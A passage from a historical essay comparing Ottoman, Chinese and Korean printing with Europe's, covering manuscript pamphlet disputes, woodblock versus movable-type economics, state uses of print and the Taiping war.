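Imported books had sold badly too. The slow-selling Avicenna that Galland saw came from the Medici press in Rome, which also printed Euclid and the geographer al-Idrisi in Arabic in the 1590s. An eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna, 1,967 of the Euclid and 1,129 of the al-Idrisi. This was partly because the press was far from its buyers and partly because European printers knew little Arabic and made many mistakes.

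Arabic type was also expensive to make. Most letters join their neighbours and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs several versions of each. In the late 1620s Carmelite missionaries took a press and 349 pieces of Arabic type to Isfahan in Iran, but apparently never printed a book with them. Antim the Iberian, a Georgian monk in Wallachia, is thought to have cast the Arabic type for a service book that he printed at a monastery there in 1701. The expense might have discouraged a private bookseller, but since one monastery could meet it, it is very unlikely to have stopped a sultan.

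The third explanation is that the existing manuscript system worked. Students and scholars copied the texts they needed, charitable foundations kept libraries, and booksellers sold second-hand manuscripts, including those from estates. A printer must pay for a whole edition and then find hundreds of buyers for the same book, while a copyist needs only one customer at a time.

Maps were the exception, because copying errors that leave a text readable can ruin a chart. In the mid-seventeenth century the capital had only fifteen mapmakers, and the scholar Katib Çelebi complained that without printing it was hard to reproduce even one page of maps. Müteferrika's first known printing was a woodblock map of the Sea of Marmara, made in 1719–20, some years before he printed any book. He began where hand-copying worked worst, which is good evidence that people felt little need to print other works.

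Satisfied readers may be only part of the explanation. In 1747, Baron Joseph von Petrasch wrote that he had heard of a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (reigned 1648–1687). He reported that the law did not forbid it, but that scribes and scholars stopped it, partly because printed books would be much cheaper. If the scribes did fear being undercut, they must have expected people to buy printed books.

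### Handwritten pamphlets and the division of Ottoman Muslims

Manuscripts could spread controversy as well as learning. In *The Order and Disorder of Communication* (2024), Shafir connects the disputes that split Ottoman Muslims in the seventeenth century with the spread of what he calls pamphlets. These were handwritten tracts, usually of two to twenty leaves, on whether some everyday practice was lawful. The writer introduced the practice, gave his verdict, cited legal authorities and sayings of the Prophet, and dealt with likely objections.

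The pamphlets were cheap because they were short. Shafir explains in Arslan's *Interview with Prof. Dr. Nir Shafir* (2024) that a copyist could finish one quickly, and that people probably passed them round with little or no binding, at a time when binding added considerably to the price of a book. Court clerks recorded them as "a pile of papers" instead of listing their titles. Shafir is unsure whether people bought and sold them. A reader who could not afford or follow a long legal commentary could pick up a pamphlet and use its arguments in the mosque or the street.

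Pamphlets also travelled a long way. Abd al-Ghani al-Nabulusi, a scholar in Damascus, wrote at least 280 works, most of them pamphlets, and organised their distribution across the empire. A man from a town near Sofia sent him questions and promised to spread his writings. One of his most popular subjects was a treatment in which doctors burned a small wound and kept it open with a chickpea to draw out harmful fluid. Muslims disagreed about whether the fluid made the patient ritually impure, and within a few years writers in Damascus, Constantinople and Edirne had written pamphlets on the question.

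The quarrel over tobacco was more public. Tobacco had recently arrived from the Americas, and jurists had to decide whether Islamic law allowed it and whether a sultan could go further than the jurists by decree. Critics now also attacked the older custom of praying at the graves of saints as a heretical departure from the law. Some of these attacks circulated under the name of Birgivi Mehmed, a revered writer who had died in 1573. He had never directly rejected the saints, but his name attracted readers that an unknown writer would not have had.

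By the middle of the century, positions on these separate questions had merged into two opposed outlooks. Someone who accepted smoking would almost certainly also defend the dance-like rituals of the Sufis, the Muslim mystics. Readers copied pamphlets on the different topics into the same volumes, which suggests they saw the topics as parts of one argument. Shafir calls the two camps Legalists, who held that the law alone could define a good Muslim, and Sufis, who respected the law but also defended mystical practice and inherited custom. Each camp called the other heretics, and by the end of the century each was demanding the other's violent suppression.

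Minkarizade Yahya, who later became chief jurisconsult, shows how a writer could reach a wide public without a press. He objected to Muslims saying that they belonged to "the religion of Abraham". The Qur'an had told the first Muslims to say so, but some people now thought it disrespectful to Muhammad. His first pamphlet, about fifteen leaves long, was too difficult for the half-educated readers he wanted to reach. He cut it to about two leaves, and it spread quickly. Katib Çelebi wrote in 1656 that there were already more than eighty pamphlets on the question. Almost all the others have vanished, but hundreds of copies of Minkarizade's survive. Some readers went on to declare anyone who used the phrase a heretic.

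Shafir attributes the disputes to social changes as well as to pamphlets. Hundreds of thousands of free-born Muslims had joined the army, the bureaucracy and the religious professions, so more people had a stake in deciding who counted as a proper Muslim. The dynasty had been promoting a stricter Sunni identity since its conflict with Shi'i Iran. An official hierarchy of jurists left other scholars looking for a way to be heard, and schools, government offices and Sufi lodges taught people to read in different ways. Short treatises copied by hand had existed for about eight hundred years, since ninth-century Baghdad, so these social changes must explain much of why they became so divisive when they did.

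It is harder to establish how much the pamphlets added. Most of the evidence about less educated Legalists comes from complaints by their learned opponents, and many of the Legalists' arguments may have spread through sermons. An older account gives the leading role to a group of charismatic preachers in Constantinople, and the surviving pamphlets do not rule out that account.

### Ottoman disorder and Europe's religious wars

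The Ottoman pamphlet disputes had political consequences. Vani Mehmed, a Legalist preacher, persuaded Mehmed IV to ban Sufi rituals and the veneration of saints' tombs. But the two camps did not form separate religious institutions or raise armies against each other. The disputes were minor compared with the conflict in Europe, where the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 alone killed millions of people.

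The empire was not peaceful, however. Rebels in the capital overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622, and revolts or depositions removed four more sultans between 1648 and 1730. Pamphlets contributed little to these upheavals, since they dealt with daily religious practice and hardly ever with palace politics. Military defeat and the growing political influence of the janissaries and townspeople mattered more.

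An earlier conflict resembles the Reformation more closely. In the early sixteenth century the Kızılbaş, followers of the Iranian ruler Shah Ismail, challenged Ottoman rule within the empire. The sultans treated their rebellion as heresy and responded by giving the empire an explicitly Sunni identity. Religious division and armed revolt thus came together in the Ottoman Empire at about the time of Luther's protest, without the help of a press, as they had among the Hussites.

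The lack of print therefore did not spare the Ottomans upheaval, since handwritten texts were enough to divide Muslims across the empire. They did not, however, have a long series of wars between rival churches on the European scale, and the lack of cheap print might help to explain that. Shafir accepts that the press could produce books by the million but doubts that larger numbers of copies change the basic way people communicate. Those numbers may still account for the Reformation's reach. But the Ottoman disputants also had no equivalent of the princes who protected Luther's followers with armies, so the Ottoman case cannot show whether cheap print or princely protection made Europe's conflict so much larger.

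## The argument that printing in China and Korea had different costs, users and purposes

China had a large trade in printed books, which Ottoman Muslims lacked. Its script of thousands of characters made movable type expensive, which is one reason to doubt that China makes a fair comparison with Europe. That cost explains why Chinese printers kept to woodblocks, but it does much less to explain what people did with the books or why disorder broke out when it did.

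### Why Chinese printers kept carving blocks

Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, treats the preference for woodblocks as a sensible commercial decision. A long Chinese text uses several thousand different characters, and a printer needs many copies of the common ones. Lin, in *Printing and Book Culture in Middle Period and Early Modern China*, reports fonts of 200,000 to 400,000 pieces, against a European set of no more than a hundred. These figures are not quite comparable, because the European one counts different letters and signs, and a European printer also needed many copies of each. But the Chinese printer still had to pay for far more metal or wood before he could print a page.

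Carving was cheap by comparison. In the late sixteenth century a carver earned 20 to 35 cash a day, roughly the price of half a kilo of pork. He only had to cut around the scribe's strokes, so he didn't need to know how to read. Walter Medhurst, a British missionary, reported in 1838 that a good carver cut about a hundred characters a day, and that work costing 60 to 80 shillings in London cost two and a half shillings in China.

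A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a publisher will print *N* different pages over the life of a font, and will print each page on *k* separate occasions. Preparing the text then costs:

Blocks: cN

Type: F + skN

Here *c* is the cost of carving a page, *F* the cost of the font and *s* the cost of setting a page in type. The publisher pays *c* only once because he keeps the block, but he pays *s* again at every reprint because the type has been reused for other pages. The figures below are illustrative, not Angeles's, and are based on costs of 10 to carve a page, 4 to set it, 2,000 for an alphabetic font and 40,000 for a Chinese font.

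| Times each page goes to print | Pages needed before an alphabetic font is cheaper than blocks | Pages needed before a Chinese font is cheaper than blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Once | About 330 | About 6,700 |
| Twice | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Three times | Never | Never |

On these figures, a European shop would recover the cost of its font with one or two books, while a Chinese shop would need a few dozen. Angeles also finds in simulations that type would be profitable in China in certain circumstances, and reports that these closely match the historical record. The known cases fit the calculation above. In 1725 the imperial workshop used more than 200,000 bronze types for an enormous encyclopaedia, so *N* was very large, and the state could afford the font. *The Book Worlds of East Asia and Europe, 1450–1850* (McDermott and Burke, 2015) mentions family genealogies in the southern prefecture of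 Huizhou as another use of type. A family would normally revise its genealogy before reprinting it, so the old blocks had little value.

Blocks also reduced the publisher's risk. European printers usually had to print 1,000 to 1,500 copies at once and hope to sell them, and many went bankrupt. A Chinese publisher could print a few dozen, store the blocks and print more when buyers appeared. Lin gives 40,000 copies as the maximum from one set of blocks.

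Guellec, in *Gutenberg revisité*, views woodblocks less favourably, as an inferior technology that China kept because switching was so expensive. The missionary William Milne's experience is a useful test of this, because he came from a country that printed with type and had no old blocks to protect. When he wanted to publish a commentary on one of St Paul's letters in the 1810s, he estimated that blocks would cost at least £50 and that type would cost much more than four times as much. Guellec may be right that history mattered, since Milne benefited from a supply of cheap carvers that had built up over centuries, but type was evidently worse value than blocks even for a newcomer.

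Taste mattered too, because educated readers prized calligraphy and a block could reproduce a scribe's hand exactly. Commercial publishers were less particular, and from the sixteenth century they increasingly used plain, boxy lettering because it was quick to carve and fitted more characters on the block, though scholars despised it.

### Why China published fewer titles

Angeles accepts that Europe produced far more books than China but denies that woodblocks were the reason, since they did not make printing more expensive. The size of the gap is uncertain. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) gives at least 3,500 editions a year in sixteenth-century Europe and fewer than 50 in Ming China. Lin's figure of about 80,000 new European books between 1501 and 1550 comes to 1,600 a year, still more than thirty times Quillette's figure for China. Lin also warns that nobody can count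 the copies printed from Chinese blocks or the number of times publishers reprinted a title. The gap in total copies may therefore have been much smaller than the gap in new titles.

Woodblock printing might have contributed to the shortage of titles in China in a way that average costs do not capture. *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025) finds that the economics of movable type encouraged European printers to produce shorter, simpler books for poorer readers, and to offer different titles instead of competing over the same ones. Buyers could therefore choose from a wider range of views. A Chinese publisher who already had the blocks for a steady seller may have had less need to look for something new, though this is conjecture.

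Censorship is another possibility. In *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840*, Xu concludes that centralised censorship probably slowed the growth of education and skills in China.

Neither explanation rules out dissidents printing pamphlets. At Medhurst's rate, ten carvers could cut a tract of 5,000 characters in five days. Carvers travelled with a few light tools, and someone else could print the sheets in another place, even decades later. A European printer had a heavy press and a stock of type that the authorities could seize. If technique had been the deciding factor, heresy should have been easier to print in China than in Europe.

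### What the Chinese printed, and for whom

Buddhists were the first to print on a large scale, because they believed that copying a sacred text or image earned religious merit. The oldest surviving printed book with a date, a *Diamond Sutra* of 868, is dedicated to the welfare of Wang Jie's parents. Between 972 and 983, printers in Chengdu produced the whole Buddhist canon from 130,000 blocks.

The state soon began using the technique to print calendars, law codes and approved editions of the Confucian classics. In 1005 the head of the Directorate of Education said that its stock of blocks had grown from under 4,000 to over 100,000 since the Song dynasty began in 960. Men taking the civil service examinations, which tested knowledge of the classics and led to government office, needed these books most. Commercial publishers sold them commentaries, model essays and cribs small enough to smuggle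 into the examination hall.

In the late Ming, from the mid-sixteenth century to 1644, publishers sold to many readers besides students. Their books included illustrated novels and plays, almanacs, household encyclopaedias, guides for merchants and guides to brothels. Scholars, families and temples also published books themselves, far more often than their European counterparts.

This market also differed from Luther's in its written language. Lutheran printers sold German texts opposing a Church whose language was Latin, and princes could adopt the local language as their own cause. Educated readers everywhere read the same literary Chinese, so a publisher could sell across the empire. The language divided readers by education more than by region, so it offered less support for a regional religious movement.

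### Printing as a support for the state

Cheng, Stasavage and Wang (2023), in *The Written Word and the Development of the State*, argue that printing strengthened Chinese government. Buddhist monks developed printing while competing with Taoists and Confucians. Carvers who learned the craft near monasteries could then cut schoolbooks, and cheaper books allowed more families to prepare a son for the examinations, which gave the state a wider choice of officials. Catholic clergy in medieval Europe had no such competitors, so they had little reason to make texts more widely available.

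To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared the number of monasteries in each prefecture under the Tang dynasty (618–907) with three outcomes under the Northern Song (960–1127): woodblock printing centres, counties with a state-supported school, and "commoner" holders of the highest degree, meaning men whose relatives had not held it in the previous five generations. They had data on up to 268 prefectures and controlled for population, province and location.

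They also used the emperor Wuzong's attack on Buddhism in 845, which destroyed more than 4,600 monasteries. Some prefectures escaped because local officials refused to act or because the court did not control the area. If monasteries left skills behind, the link should be stronger in those prefectures.

| Outcome under the Northern Song | Change per extra Tang monastery, all prefectures | Where the persecution did not happen | Where it did |
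|---|---|---|---|
| Printing centres | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Counties with a state-supported school | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Commoner degree-holders | 1.1 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

The pattern fits the argument, but Cheng and colleagues call their results suggestive. The persecution did not strike prefectures at random, and those that suffered it had about twice the population of the others. The comparison also links monasteries to each outcome separately and does not test whether printing produced the schools or the degrees. Monasteries lodged poor students and let them use their libraries, so they could have helped commoners earn degrees even if they had printed nothing.

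Even with those doubts, the Chinese case fits the Reformation analogy awkwardly. Religious competition came before printing and helped create it, and one of the main uses of cheap books was to train men who wanted to serve the emperor.

### Korea's royal type and its unused alphabet

Korean metal type probably began as a response to shortages of books and suitable wood, an explanation Hippe adopts from the Korean scholar Sohn. In 1127 the Song court fled to southern China, and book exports to Korea almost stopped. In the same year, a struggle for the throne destroyed part of the Korean royal library. The wood that Chinese carvers preferred was scarce in Korea, but metalworking was highly developed.

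Under the Choson dynasty, which ruled from 1392 to 1910, type remained largely the business of the royal foundry. The court typically printed at most a few hundred copies of a work and gave them to officials and schools. Provincial offices could carve blocks when they needed more copies. Type made economic sense for a court that wanted many different works in small editions, because it could spread the cost of a font over many pages. Private publishers could not do the same, because the government suppressed unofficial use of the presses and Confucians generally disapproved of selling books for profit.

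In 1443 King Sejong's new alphabet removed what looks like the main technical obstacle. It had 28 letters, and ordinary people could learn it quickly. Sejong wanted them to understand legal proceedings, and he also needed a reliable way to record the pronunciation of Chinese. He did not intend the alphabet to replace written Chinese, which remained the language of government and scholarship.

Officials objected to the Korean alphabet on the grounds that wider literacy would expose the government to criticism, and that nobody would spend years on the classics if reading became easy. Buddhists, who had lost state support, used the alphabet to spread their teachings. Early in the sixteenth century, King Yeonsangun banned it after someone used it to write an attack on him, and he had books written in it burned. It came back into use after a coup removed him.

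Hippe observes that a pure "alphabet effect", in which letters alone make printing powerful, could not apply to Korea. Part of the reason is that Korean writing groups its letters into square syllables, and printers cast each syllable as one piece. They needed about 2,350 different pieces, so the alphabet saved them much less than it might seem.

A publisher who couldn't afford type could have carved Korean text on wood, as publishers in Seoul did with popular novels in the nineteenth century. The price of type therefore cannot explain why Korea went so long without a trade in cheap books in its own script. Court control, the low standing of the alphabet among the educated and a small market are better explanations.

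Hippe draws the same contrast between Europe and both the Ottoman Empire and Korea. In Europe, the Church bought books from private printers, and rival governments could not enforce one another's bans. In Korea, the government owned the technology and was also its most likely customer, so an entrepreneur had nobody to sell to. Hippe admits not knowing why no one at court took the technique into private business. The Ottoman part of the comparison is the weakest, because it accepts the ban of 1485 that Schwartz could not find. The Korean part doesn't depend on that ban and is more convincing.

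### Dissent in late Ming print

The Chinese book trade carried unorthodox ideas. The best-known case is Li Zhi, a retired official who denied that Confucius's judgements should settle right and wrong for every age. He published *A Book for Burning* in 1590. The government arrested him in 1602 and ordered his works destroyed, and he killed himself in prison. Publishers kept selling his books. McDermott and Burke's volume reproduces pages from one of the banned editions.

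Lin cites the historian Kai-wing Chow's view that the growth of printing loosened the ties between the state, the educated elite and Confucian orthodoxy. This affected belief, but it produced no separate church or army. Some writers also avoided printing dangerous texts. The owner of a manuscript of the erotic novel *The Plum in the Golden Vase* refused to let friends publish it because he feared the consequences, and the novel did not appear in print until 1618.

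The Ming dynasty collapsed in civil war less than a century after commercial printing took off, but the similarity to Europe's timing is probably a coincidence. The rebels who took Beijing in 1644 gained strength from famine, heavy taxes and unpaid soldiers. The scholars who used print most actively in politics belonged to the Restoration Society, which built a following by publishing anthologies of examination essays. They wanted to influence appointments and policy, and did not plan to overthrow the dynasty.

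China also had religious revolts long before it had printing. The Yellow Turbans, followers of a Taoist healer, rose against the Han dynasty in 184, some five centuries before anyone printed a book. Like the Hussites, they show that a religious movement could mobilise people without printing.

### The Taiping war and its printed tract

The Taiping war of 1851 to 1864 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that China was calm. It killed at least 20 million people, several times as many as the Thirty Years' War, and its leader took his religion partly from a printed book.

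Hong Xiuquan was a village schoolteacher who repeatedly failed the examinations in Canton. In 1836 he received *Good Words to Admonish the Age*, a Protestant tract by Liang Fa, a former block carver whom Milne had baptised. Liang and his helpers handed out such tracts to candidates at the examinations. Hong barely looked at his copy. After failing again in 1837, he fell ill and had visions of a bearded old man who commanded him to destroy demons. He read the tract properly in 1843 and decided that the old man was God and that he himself was Jesus's younger brother.

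Printing played a part in this. Cheap carving made it possible to give tracts away, and the examinations brought thousands of ambitious and often disappointed readers to one city. Without the tract, Hong might never have interpreted his visions as he did.

The tract explains much less about the war. Most people who received a copy did not rebel, and Hong left his unread for years. His friend Feng Yunshan built the movement in the hills of Guangxi, largely by preaching to poor farmers and miners who were in conflict with their neighbours and had little protection from the state. The Qing government had recently lost a war with Britain and was short of money and reliable troops. The tract's foreign doctrine was new, but China had been printing for more than a thousand years, so the arrival of the technology can hardly have set off the war.

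Korea had a similar but smaller rising. Choe Je-u, who founded the Donghak ("Eastern Learning") religion in 1860, wrote hymns in the Korean alphabet, and his followers printed them in the 1880s. Donghak networks helped organise a large peasant revolt in 1894, but its immediate cause was extortion by a local magistrate.

### What cost and institutions each explain

| Fact | Explanation from cost and script | Explanation from institutions |
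|---|---|---|
| Chinese publishers preferred woodblocks | Strong | Hardly needed |
| Korea's court used metal type | Reasonable, for many works in small editions | Strong: the treasury paid and private printers were kept out |
| Korea long had no cheap trade in its own alphabet | Weak, since carvers could cut it on wood | Strong |
| China published fewer titles than Europe | Weak for average cost, possible for the publisher's risk | Possible, through censorship |
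| Late Ming dissent led to no lasting schism | None: cheap carving should have helped dissenters | Fairly strong |
| The Taiping war came in the 1850s | None | Weak, since the examinations and censorship were centuries old |

The late Ming government could not keep Li Zhi's books off the market, so censorship is not the best explanation for the absence of a schism. China had no single church whose unity a heretic could break. Buddhism, Taoism and Confucianism had coexisted for centuries, and many people drew on all three. China also had no territorial princes who could defy the emperor to protect a dissident, as Luther's prince did in Saxony.

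Hong eventually obtained that kind of protection by force. His army captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years. There, outside the emperor's control, the Taiping printed their own scriptures with the same woodblock method the emperors had used, and set examinations on them.
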